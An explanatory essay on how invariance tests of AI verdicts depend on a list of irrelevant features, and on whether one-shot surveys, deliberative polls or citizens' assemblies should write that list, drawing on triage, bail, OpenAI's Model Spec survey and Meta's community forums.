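# Citizens' assemblies, deliberative polls and collective constitutions as sources of normative standards for AI

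## Why testing an AI's verdicts requires a list of irrelevant features

Auditors often test an AI system for bias by changing one fact about a case and checking whether the system's judgment changes. The test makes sense only once someone has decided which facts should make no difference, and people disagree about many of them. One proposal is to let members of the public decide after learning about the question and discussing it with one another. The main ways of doing this are citizens' assemblies, deliberative polls and collectively written "constitutions" for AI models. Ordinary opinion surveys are a much cheaper alternative.

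### Two patients and one bed

Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed left and two patients who need it. An AI system reads both files and ranks the patients. The files match in diagnosis, vital signs, medical history and estimated chance of survival, and differ only in age. Patient A is 45 and patient B is 70. In other versions, the files differ only in income, or in whether the patient has children. The ranking is the system's *verdict*, its judgment on the case. Age, income and parenthood are *features*, facts about a case that a tester can vary while holding the rest fixed.

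The tester swaps the two patients' ages, changes nothing else and asks for a second ranking. If patient A, who was younger before the swap, ranks first before it and patient B ranks first after it, the younger patient has won both times. This is a failure if age is on the list of features that should not affect who gets the bed. If patient A ranks first both times, the system passes on this pair. An *invariance test* is a collection of such pairs. The same method works for systems that judge one patient at a time. If f(x) is the verdict on file x, and x′ is the same file with one listed feature altered, the system passes when f(x) = f(x′).

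The tester doesn't need to know who should get the bed. If age is irrelevant, the right ranking is the same before and after the swap, so if the system gives two different rankings, at least one is wrong, though the tester cannot tell which. Courts rely on a related idea when they follow precedent. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025), a study of tax-preparation software, makes the link explicit by explaining that a tester can check software by comparing like cases, even without an authoritative answer to each one.

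The argument does not cover cases that are nearly tied. Patients who match in everything but age may have equal claims, and a system that in effect tossed a coin between them would change its ranking about half the time, whatever their ages. Careful auditors therefore check both whether the ranking changes and whether the older patient loses more often than chance would explain. They also measure how much a system's answers vary on identical input. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran ten models five times on the same 352 children's emergency cases. One model gave the same answer in all five runs on fewer than 4 percent of the cases, and they dropped it from the bias analysis.

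Changing one feature and nothing else is difficult. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), another audit of emergency triage, switched each patient's gender and first name together, and drew the new name from a pool matched to the patient's race so that the swap did not introduce a second difference. Aljohani and colleagues instead added a line about a feature the file had not mentioned. With one small general-purpose model, adding that the patient needed an interpreter changed 26 percent of the verdicts, but adding that the patient spoke English changed 19 percent, so much of the movement came from adding any line at all. Software engineers call the wider family of such methods metamorphic testing, and *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview of its use on language models, warns that a paraphrase can also change a text's meaning without the tester intending it.

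### Checking verdicts that nobody can mark

A test that needs no answer key is attractive for systems whose verdicts people cannot easily check. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes such a test for systems that outperform every human examiner. Legal decisions are also hard to check, because a court that keeps a suspect in jail never learns whether that person would have offended if released, and people disagree about what a fair decision would have been. Under the paper's general framework, if several inputs stand in some relation P, then the right answers, whatever they are, must stand in a relation Q. A system whose outputs break Q has made a mistake somewhere. The simplest case is invariance, where the right answers must be the same. The paper applies the framework to chess, forecasting and law.

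One of the two legal experiments used a model trained to predict whether the facts of a case amounted to a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Fluri and colleagues reworded a single fact without altering its meaning, a change almost anyone would accept as irrelevant. When they picked the fact at random, the verdict flipped only if the model had already been close to 50–50. When they reworded the fact to which the model gave most weight, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped. Testing randomly chosen rewordings can therefore make a system look much more consistent than it is.

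In the other experiment, Fluri and colleagues wrote ten altered criminal records for each of 1,560 real defendants, some plainly better and some plainly worse than the original, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. A worse record should never improve a defendant's chances, but in 78 cases, or 5 percent, the verdict moved the wrong way. Only ten of these were outright reversals, three from refusing bail to granting it and seven from granting it to refusing it. The others involved an answer of "undecided". A criminal record is supposed to matter to bail, so this experiment tests whether the record counts in the right direction, not whether the model ignores irrelevant features. The models are also long out of date, so the lasting contribution is the method.

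Some of the same researchers later returned to forecasting, where predictions can eventually be checked against outcomes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9 on some checks. But when they adjusted a forecaster to pass particular checks, it did no better on other checks and its forecasts did not improve. Consistent answers can also be wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) put reworded finance questions to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and counted 2,014 wrong answers, 60 percent of which were highly consistent across the variants. Fluri and colleagues had already noted that passing their checks proves nothing, even though failing one reveals a fault. For example, a system that always gave the bed to the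 patient least likely to survive would pass the age test.

### Two ways for the list to be wrong

Fluri and colleagues kept mostly to rules that nobody would dispute. A test that changes facts about people, rather than wording, requires *relevance judgments*, which are decisions about whether a given feature should affect a given kind of verdict. Making these judgments can take a lot of work. For *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the largest legal test to follow Fluri's, a team of legal experts listed 65 features that should not influence a criminal sentence in China. The researchers then altered these features one at a time in 1,100 court documents, producing 177,100 versions. With the models' randomness turned down, changing a listed feature altered the output in more than 15 percent of documents on average, and 14 of 15 models showed bias in a systematic direction.

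If a test's list omits an irrelevant feature, a system biased by that feature can still pass. By Hu and colleagues' count, earlier fairness benchmarks covered at most nine features, nearly all of them demographic. Tests built on those lists would have missed bias linked to the level of the court hearing the case, which was among the most biased features on Hu and colleagues' longer list, which also covered procedure.

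The opposite mistake, listing a feature that ought to count, penalises a sound system. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas the judges had responded to sympathy. An invariance test that listed sympathy for the defendant as irrelevant would pass GPT-4o and fail the judges. That may be the correct result, but *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, treats the same finding as a limitation of the AI, on the ground that experienced judges know when strict adherence to precedent would produce injustice. If the article is right, the test would penalise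 the judges for sound judgement.

Each entry on the list also has to name the kind of verdict it applies to. Hu and colleagues generally treated a defendant's occupation as irrelevant, but they excluded certain crimes from that comparison, such as bribery, because whether someone holds an office is relevant to judging them for taking a bribe.

### Three kinds of feature

A tester hardly needs to consult the public about features that almost everyone would reject as reasons to give one patient a bed over another, such as wealth or religion. The German government's proposed law on who should get intensive care in a pandemic listed ethnic origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation among the grounds on which nobody may be disadvantaged.

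Other features are disputed. In intensive care, the obvious ones are age, dependants and past conduct. The German bill also ruled out age. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people who had chosen between two patients for one kidney. Most of the people favoured the younger patient, the lighter drinker and the patient with more dependants, though about 17 percent of their answers went against the majority choice. The models mostly sided with the majority on age and drinking but split on dependants, with Claude 3.5 Haiku preferring the patient who had fewer. A test based on the German bill would fail a system for favouring the young, while one based on the survey majority would not, and the paired-case method provides no way to determine which test is right.

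Other features matter only because of their bearing on something else. BAGSO's *Stellungnahme zur Verfassungsbeschwerde IfSG*, a statement by Germany's federation of senior citizens' organisations, quotes at length the German law as passed, which let doctors consider a patient's other illnesses only to the extent that these considerably reduced the chance of surviving the current one in the short term. Such a feature often works as a *proxy*, a feature that carries information about another one, as a postcode does about ethnicity or income. Proxies cause two problems. A system that is never given a patient's ethnicity can still respond to it through the postcode, and a system that responds to age may be using it to estimate something every doctor would accept as relevant.

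Age is an awkward case. The German law listed it among criteria that have no effect on short-term survival, while *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) describes age as a strong predictor of outcomes in Covid-19 patients and adds that ethicists disagree about using it. The AWMF, the umbrella body of Germany's medical societies, agreed in its comments on the draft law that nobody should be disadvantaged because of age or frailty *per se*, which still allows both to count as evidence about survival. Whether a system is wrong to rank the younger patient first therefore depends on what the test files contain. If both files already state the patients' chances of survival, as they do in the running example, age gives no further legitimate reason to prefer either patient. If the files omit those chances, the system may be using age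 to estimate them.

Aljohani and colleagues instructed every model to disregard a list of features that included recent hospital stays and concerns about safety at home, but they acknowledge that both can sometimes affect how urgently a child needs care. Adding a concern about safety at home changed 35 percent of one model's verdicts, nearly always towards greater urgency. They call every such change "counterfactual sensitivity" and reserve "potential bias" for changes that have no clinical justification. This is a sensible way to report the results, but someone still has to decide which features are relevant. Because a model could pass the test by ignoring every added detail, they also checked whether the models responded to a relevant one. When they added that a child was having a seizure, the model that had scored best on the irrelevant features raised the urgency in every case where a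 change from its earlier verdict could be measured.

### Who should write the list

Legal experts wrote the list for Hu and colleagues, and researchers and clinicians wrote the one for the triage audit. In Germany, parliament wrote the list, and what happened to it shows that getting the content right may not be enough. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) ordered the legislature to protect disabled people from disadvantage when intensive care runs short, and the law on intensive care followed a year later. In 2025, after a complaint by medical workers, the court struck that law down because the power to regulate the matter belonged to the states, not the federal parliament (Library of Congress, *Germany*, 2025). The court did not rule on whether age or frailty should count.

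One way to have the public write the list is a *one-shot poll*, which records people's answers once, without first giving them balanced information or a chance to discuss the question. Its results show what people think without that preparation, including people who have never thought about the question before.

A *citizens' assembly* brings together ordinary people, chosen by lot to mirror a population, to learn about a question, discuss it and make joint recommendations. A *citizens' jury* is a smaller version.

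A *deliberative poll* also selects its members by lot and gives them information and time to talk. They do not have to agree, because the result comes from a confidential questionnaire that each member answers before and after the discussion.

AI developers use *constitution* to mean a written set of principles for training a model or guiding its behaviour. In the collective version, members of the public propose the principles and vote on them.

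Learning and discussion take a lot of time and money, so the case for them depends on what they add to a poll. One question is whether the deliberated answer is more *stable*, meaning that it stays the same over time, under rewording, after new arguments, or with a different panel. Stability is a concern for the hospital bed, since *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes that studies of kidney allocation have found individuals' answers both diverse and unstable. If the list changed from one month to the next, the same AI system could pass in March and fail in April. The other question is whether the deliberated answer is more *legitimate*, both in the sense that people accept the authority of those who gave it and in the sense that they have good reason to.

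## The case for one-shot surveys

The simplest way to find out which features the public thinks should count is to ask many people and add up their answers. Saying that the public backs a list of irrelevant features is a claim about a whole population, and surveys are designed to measure what populations think.

Surveys are also cheap. For *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) paid 505 UK residents at most £4.50 each, or less than £2,300 in all, to answer questions about who should get a scarce ventilator. Large samples also make estimates more precise. In a random sample of n people, the usual margin of error on a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving a particular answer. When opinion is almost evenly split, the margin is about 4 percentage points for 505 people and 15 for a panel of 40.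 In the ventilator survey, 57 percent said that having dependants should count in a patient's favour, which differs from an even split by more than the margin for 505 people but less than the margin for 40. Paid online panels are not random samples, so the true uncertainty is larger, but anyone who doubts the result can put the same questions to a different sample.

Survey researchers also have fewer ways to influence the outcome. The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose the experts, the briefing papers and the facilitators, and any of these choices could bias the result. The wording of a survey can bias it too, but other researchers can read the whole questionnaire, change a phrase and measure the difference. A defender of surveys can add that people who have spent several days studying a question no longer resemble the public they came from. If the standard is meant to reflect what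 the public thinks, there is a case for using the answers people give without preparation.

### Asking directly whether a feature should count

In the direct method, researchers describe a decision, name a feature and ask respondents whether using that feature is fair. They then set a threshold, such as a simple majority, for listing a feature as irrelevant.

*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) did this for COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of offending and that some US judges used in bail decisions. Of the 576 Americans surveyed in autumn 2017, 380 came from a sample built to resemble the census and 196 were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each of ten kinds of information was fair to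 use in bail decisions. The table gives the Mechanical Turk workers' answers, leaving out neutral ones.

| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 30% | 64% |
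| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

By simple majority, the bottom five would go on the list. A tester would then expect the same bail verdict however many of the defendant's friends had been arrested, for example. None of the five is race or gender, so a list copied from anti-discrimination law would have missed them all. People in the census-like sample put the features in a similar order but agreed less about them.

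The survey also partly explained the disagreement. Respondents rated each feature on eight properties, including whether it was reliable, private, relevant to the decision, under the person's control, and a possible cause of breaching bail. Using only these ratings and the same weights for everyone, a simple statistical model correctly predicted whether a respondent would call a feature fair in about 87 or 88 percent of cases, depending on the sample. Respondents disagreed much more about the properties themselves, especially those concerning cause and effect. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues inferred that most of the moral disagreement came from disagreement about facts. They hoped to settle the facts with data and learn people's shared moral reasoning from surveys.

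Relevance to the decision was by far the most influential property in the model. Each extra point on that scale multiplied the odds of a "fair" answer by 2.47, compared with 1.29 for the next strongest property. Calling a feature relevant to a decision comes close to calling it fair to use, so the model may partly have been predicting a judgment from a restatement of it. That weakens what would otherwise be a strong argument for using survey data instead of a weekend of discussion.

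Chan and colleagues let the public propose the features as well as rate them. In June 2020 they asked 525 UK residents to type in features that doctors should consider when there are too few ventilators, and features that it would be morally wrong to consider. The most common answers to the second question were race (56 percent), gender (45 percent) and economic status (41 percent). Later that year a separate group of 505 people rated 30 features drawn from these answers, from −3 (should count strongly against the patient) through 0 (should not count) to +3 (should count strongly in the patient's favour).

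An average near zero on this scale can mean that people think a feature is irrelevant or that they disagree about the direction in which it should count, so the researchers ran two statistical tests on each feature. One checked whether the share of people giving a nonzero answer differed from half, and the other checked whether the average differed from zero. For a patient who is a politician, the average was 0.13 and more than three-quarters of respondents answered zero, so the public regards this feature as irrelevant. For a patient who would have a low quality of life after treatment, the average was only 0.03, yet 59 percent of respondents thought the feature should count but disagreed about the direction. A tester who looked only at averages would wrongly list this second feature as irrelevant too.

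For the two patients competing for a bed, these results would rule out considering income but allow considering parenthood. Allowing parenthood to count departs from the British Medical Association's guidance, which does not give priority to patients with dependants.

### Inferring weights from choices

People may not know how much a feature sways them, or may not care to admit it. Researchers can instead infer its weight from choices between cases, using a method called *conjoint analysis*. For the hospital bed, a computer would generate pairs of patients, drawing each patient's age, income and number of children at random, and each respondent would choose who gets the bed in a dozen or so pairs. The researchers would then calculate

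effect of youth = P(chosen, if younger) − P(chosen, if older).

The computer assigns the other features at random, so they are about equally common among younger and older patients and their effects largely cancel out. An effect of 0 means age made no difference on average, and an effect of 1 means respondents always chose the younger patient. Each respondent sees only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, but researchers can pool the answers, so one survey can vary many features at once.

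Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, applied the method to self-driving cars. Visitors to their website chose whom a car with failed brakes should spare. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied nine factors, including age, gender, fitness, social status and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When one group was young and the other old, visitors spared the young about three times in four, a difference in probability of 0.49.

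Among the 492,921 visitors who answered questions about themselves, no preference changed direction with sex, age, education, income, politics or religion. Preferences varied more between countries. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in a group made up largely of Latin American countries.

The statistical error on the age effect was just 0.0008, but that figure covers only chance variation, not any bias from visitors choosing to take part. Awad and colleagues replied that differences between countries on the site matched known cultural differences. This is some reassurance, but it does not show that the visitors from any one country resembled its population.

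Another difficulty in using such results to write an invariance test is that choices show what influenced people, which may include things they would reject as reasons. Visitors to the site also favoured athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. If a tester listed only the features with no measurable effect, the test would omit social status, and a system that preferred executives would pass. Awad and colleagues argued that policymakers should know the public's preferences and be ready to explain any departure from them, but did not recommend following them that far. Germany, for example, would have to explain why its ethics commission on automated driving had ruled out distinctions based on age.

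### Conflicting answers about age

Whether age belongs on the list depends heavily on how researchers ask. Visitors to the Moral Machine strongly favoured the young. In Chan and colleagues' open-ended survey, 81 percent named age as something doctors should consider. But when their other sample rated a patient who "is older" than the competing patient, only 21 percent said this should count against the older patient, and the average answer was 0.47 in that patient's favour. Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020) put hypothetical triage dilemmas to the UK public in *Which factors should be included in triage?* Chan and colleagues report that those respondents preferred an older but less frail patient to a younger, frailer one.

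Part of the conflict arises because people used age as a proxy for other considerations. When respondents to the open-ended survey explained why age mattered, 64 percent of their explanations were medical, such as life expectancy or the prospect of recovery. The rating survey listed those considerations separately, so respondents had less need to use age as a substitute. The open-ended survey's instructions also gave age as an example, which probably inflated the 81 percent figure.

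On the rating scale, respondents on average favoured patients who were physically fit (+0.63), but also those who were frail (+0.41) and those likely to need the ventilator for a long time (+0.35). They may have been reluctant to count anything against a sick person, in which case the positive score for older patients is weak evidence of their views on age. The results on disability raise a similar doubt. In Chan and colleagues' survey, 37 percent of respondents wanted disability to count in a patient's favour and 20 percent wanted it to count against, whereas an earlier study that made people choose between patients had found a small preference for those without disabilities. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that some of their neutral respondents might also have chosen the non-disabled patient if forced to pick.

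The open question and the rating scale give consistent results for race, so a tester could rely on either. No single result here would justify putting age on the list or leaving it off.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

AI developers have used surveys to revise their own rules. OpenAI trains and evaluates its models using its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants them to behave. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, pilot studies with around 1,000 people influenced some of the spec's wording. In August 2025, the company described a later, more ambitious survey.

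OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third in the United States, all of whom could read English. They did not read the Spec. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot on subjects where the best answer is open to dispute, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. Three responses represented different opinions about how to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants also rated criteria for a good response and wrote some of their own.

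OpenAI compared these rankings with the Spec by having a reasoning model apply the Spec to rank the same responses. GPT-5 Thinking's rankings matched the participants' about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

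The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it looks. The ranking model's earlier training included data on human preferences, so it may have favoured popular responses regardless of the Spec's content. The Spec is also loosely worded in places, and OpenAI acknowledged that a different model might apply it differently. The rankings also leave a gap for an invariance test, because people ranked whole responses on fairness and did not say which features should be irrelevant to a verdict.

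OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher caught things the automated version missed, including that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI staff reviewed the final proposals and decided which to adopt, without taking them back to the participants.

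According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an outside firm, one change OpenAI adopted allows a model to write political content for a broad audience, even about a specific politician or party, provided the content does not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt despite substantial support. Many participants wanted models to write political content tailored to particular audiences, which the company refused because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale. Many also wanted erotica for consenting adults, which it postponed until it had done more research and product work. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation.

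The survey was therefore advisory. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that staff from across the company approve the final text, and lists public feedback as one of several sources of changes. This is a weak objection to surveys in particular, since a company could overrule an assembly just as easily.

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers returned to the data and used the participants' criteria to investigate why participants preferred some responses (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). After cleaning, they had about 15,000 criteria, each rated from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), covering 986 requests. One request came from a manager who considered women too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. The criteria that emerged from the ratings included warning the manager about the legal penalties and challenging the stereotype.

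In a new round, 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries ranked new responses to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The scores put about 75 percent of pairs in the same order as the group's average ranking, so the criteria captured the group's view better than individuals' views. Because the returning participants saw new responses, the round does not show whether they would have repeated their original rankings, and people often change their survey answers when asked again.

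### Judging items in isolation

OpenAI acknowledges the main weakness of its survey, which is that participants judged differences in behaviour "in isolation, without weighing tradeoffs between principles". Someone could approve of erotica for adults without thinking about children's safety or about users becoming emotionally reliant on a chatbot. A political message tailored to one reader can look harmless, but OpenAI was worried about millions of such messages. Chan and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their respondents had heard no arguments for or against counting a feature, and might have answered differently if they had.

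A better survey could fix much of this. Conjoint analysis already forces respondents to make trade-offs between features. Someone who thinks dependants and waiting time both matter, for example, still has to choose between a patient with more dependants and one who has waited longer. Researchers could treat principles the same way by asking people to choose between complete policies. A question about whether a chatbot should write erotica could become a choice between banning it and allowing it with identity checks, with the drawbacks of each spelled out.

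Researchers could also address the problem with age. They could ask half the sample about an older patient and the other half about a younger one, which would expose any general reluctance to count features against people. They could state that both patients have the same chance of survival, so that respondents don't treat age as a sign of it. After a series of choices, they could show respondents which features had influenced them and ask whether those features should have. Someone who had repeatedly saved the executive could then say that social status ought not to count. Letting people decline to choose would also help. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often declined when two patients differed only slightly, even on a feature they had called relevant. Random recruitment would deal with much of the self-selection on the Moral Machine site, but it would cost more.

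Consequences at scale are harder to build into a survey. To judge a rule that will govern every hospital or every conversation with a chatbot, respondents need information about its effects, and someone has to choose that information. This weakens the argument that a survey records opinion before organisers can influence it. Researchers could reduce the problem by briefing a randomly chosen half of the sample and comparing the two halves, which would keep a record of unbriefed opinion and measure how much the briefing changed people's answers.

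But even respondents who are briefed read the material alone, and they cannot get answers to questions the survey's designers did not foresee. Someone who thinks age should decide who gets a hospital bed never has to defend that view to a 70-year-old. Kuylen explains in *Does the public think age matters in COVID-19 triage?* that the research team chose eight hours of guided deliberation over an opinion poll because it wanted informed and considered opinions on that question.

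## The case for citizens' assemblies, juries and deliberative polls

The best-known argument for seeking informed and considered opinions comes from James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the deliberative poll and directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Such a poll measures what he calls *considered judgment*, the view a person holds after hearing balanced information and opposing arguments.

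### Fishkin's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Many people answer survey questions without much thought or information.
2. Balanced information, and discussion with people who see things differently, correct this.
3. When a random sample of the public has gone through that process, its answers show what the whole public would think under the same conditions.

If all three are true, an auditor who wants the public's list of irrelevant features should ask a sample of people who have deliberated, even when their answers differ from poll results.

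In October 2023, Meta used the method for questions about AI. With Fishkin's lab, it brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a weekend of online discussion about how chatbots should behave. A control group of 1,108 people answered the same questionnaires but did not take part in the event. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, which bear on every step of the argument.

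One answer among thousands hardly changes a survey's result, so people have little reason to study a question before answering, but most answer anyway. Before the forum, only about 30 percent of the American participants could identify an accurate description of how chatbots work, yet about 90 percent had an opinion on a typical proposal for what chatbots should do.

People can have thoughtful moral opinions about technology they don't understand. Someone who can't explain what a language model is may still have a firm and sensible view about chatbots that pretend to be human. Similarly, most people can draw on first-hand knowledge of ageing and raising children when they consider who should get a hospital bed. A defender of deliberation can reply that judgments about relevance often depend on facts. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues traced most of the disagreement about bail to differing beliefs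 about what causes what, and respondents to the ventilator survey mostly defended the use of age on medical grounds. Fishkin's starting point is therefore more convincing for proxies, whose relevance depends on what they predict, than for a feature such as religion, which people reject on principle.

Discussion might also fail to improve anyone's opinion. The organisers choose the information, confident speakers can dominate, and a group that leans one way at the start can become more extreme. To guard against these problems, deliberative polls have outsiders vet the briefing, a moderator share out speaking time, and members record their final views in private.

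The 2023 results give these safeguards some support. People who had used chatbots and people who hadn't generally moved closer together. But the gap between Brazilian men and women on whether chatbots should be human-like widened from 7 percentage points to 14, and the youngest Germans moved further from older Germans on whether chatbots may give offensive answers. Convergence also doesn't prove that people thought better, because they could converge by going along with the group. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points in every country, which raises the concern that the event promoted AI, since it was organised with an AI company. But agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, which promotional material would be unlikely to cause.

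Participants learned a modest amount. The share who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose by 20 points in Germany and 7 in Brazil. After the weekend, fewer than half of the Brazilians could answer any one of the five factual questions correctly.

A more serious gap in the evidence is that the control group received neither briefing papers nor discussion. The comparison therefore shows the effect of the whole process, but not whether discussion added anything to the reading. This matters because a survey that briefs its respondents is cheaper, so deliberation has to improve on it. Testing whether it does would take a third group that received the briefing but never met.

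The weakest step is generalizing from the sample to the public. YouGov, a polling company, interviewed about 16,000 members of its online panels, which people choose to join. A third said they were interested in the forum, and fewer than one in ten of the 16,000 took part. Chang and colleagues adjusted the results to match each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. They also checked whether participants started with the same opinions as the controls. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, the two groups differed on at most three of 36 proposals, about as many as chance would produce. In Germany they differed on 13, although the gaps were mostly small.

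From this, Chang and colleagues concluded that the results generalise to each country's population. But the controls had also said they were interested in taking part, so matching them shows only that the people who turned up resembled other volunteers. Volunteers may still differ from the two-thirds who weren't interested, and comparing participants with that group would be a much better test.

### How organisers run a deliberation

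The standard way to choose members is with two lotteries. Organisers send invitations to randomly chosen addresses, then draw members from the people who accept. The second draw is usually stratified, meaning that organisers divide the volunteers into groups by age, sex, education and so on, and fill a fixed number of places from each. If a fifth of the population is over 65, eight of 40 places go to people over 65. Stratifying corrects for some groups accepting less often, but not for differences within a group, such as politically engaged pensioners being more likely to accept than other pensioners. Meta's forum used YouGov's panels instead of the first lottery.

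Members receive briefing material that sets out proposals with arguments for and against each. For Meta's 2023 forum, an advisory committee vetted this material and supplied many of the experts. In an assembly, much of the briefing consists of talks.

Members then discuss the proposals in groups of around ten. Meta's participants met by video in 166 groups, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Software moderated the discussions by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who had said nothing, intervening when someone was uncivil and moving the group through the agenda.

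Near the end of each session, the group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. The experts answer them in a plenary session with all the groups.

*The result.* A deliberative poll ends with the second questionnaire. In an assembly or jury, members draft recommendations and then vote on them.

*The control group.* People change their survey answers for all sorts of reasons, including news stories and simply having seen the question before. A deliberative poll with a control group can allow for this by calculating

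effect of taking part = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before).

One proposal would have let chatbots use a person's past conversations without telling that person. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), support fell from 5.08 to 4.02 among Brazilian participants and rose from 5.75 to 5.85 among the controls. The estimated effect is therefore about −1.15.

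Correcting for changes in the control group can change the conclusion about whether discussion had an effect. German participants' support for making chatbots as human-like as possible without informing the user fell by 0.69, but support also fell by 0.50 among the German controls, who had discussed nothing. The remaining difference of 0.19 could easily be chance.

### What moved in Meta's 2023 forum

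The table gives the estimated effect of taking part for six of the 36 proposals. An asterisk marks effects that Chang and colleagues found statistically significant.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without informing the user | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
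| Rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations | +0.30 | +1.01* | +0.13 | +0.39 |
| Present international organisations' perspectives even if they conflict with local ones | −0.55* | −0.09 | +0.49* | −0.25 |
| Let assistants give answers some people find offensive | −0.43 | +0.10 | −0.47 | +0.44 |
| Limit chatbots to friendly, not romantic, conversation | +0.32 | −0.43* | +0.24 | +0.25 |

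Taking part had a significant effect on views about seven of the 36 proposals in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. That is 30 significant effects out of a possible 144, compared with about seven expected by chance. No proposal showed a significant effect in all four countries, and on a few, such as the one on international organisations, views moved in opposite directions in different countries.

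The true count may be lower than 30, because the significance tests treated participants as independent, and people who spend a weekend talking in the same group can influence each other's answers. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a group and ρ is the correlation between its members' answers. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.05, the 393 Americans would provide as much information as about 271 independent participants.

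Even so, some of the changes were large enough to alter the result of a vote. Before the weekend, 44 percent of Americans favoured letting chatbots use past conversations without informing the user, and 36 percent opposed it. Afterwards, 34 percent favoured it and 52 percent opposed it. Opinion in Spain also reversed. A rule based on the first questionnaire would have been the opposite of what the participants wanted two days later.

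Other changes in opinion came from people forming a view for the first time. Americans' support for keeping an entertaining chatbot to its own persona rose from 43 to 58 percent, mostly matched by a fall in "don't know" answers from 24 to 13 percent. Opposition fell by less than 3 points.

On most proposals, participants' opinions changed no more than the control group's, or the difference was too small for samples of this size to detect. Large majorities wanted to limit chatbots to friendly companionship both before and after the event. The lab argues that such results also matter because these opinions survived exposure to the counter-arguments. That is a fair point about what participants ended up believing, though an unchanged average can hide people who switched in opposite directions. On questions where the average doesn't change, an ordinary survey would give much the same answer for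 far less money, but nobody, including an auditor, knows beforehand which questions those will be.

Deliberation also does little to fix a questionnaire that never asks people to choose between options. After a weekend of discussion, 61 percent of Brazilian participants wanted chatbots to prioritise standard responses that don't rely on user data, and 83 percent wanted them to use people's online activity, with permission, to personalise responses. At least 44 percent therefore supported both. They may have wanted standard responses by default and personal ones on request, but someone writing a test would have to guess. OpenAI's survey had the same weakness.

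### Later forums on AI agents

Meta held another forum in October 2024, this time about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. Participants considered how far agents should personalise their behaviour and act without being asked. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) also reports a control group of 1,033.

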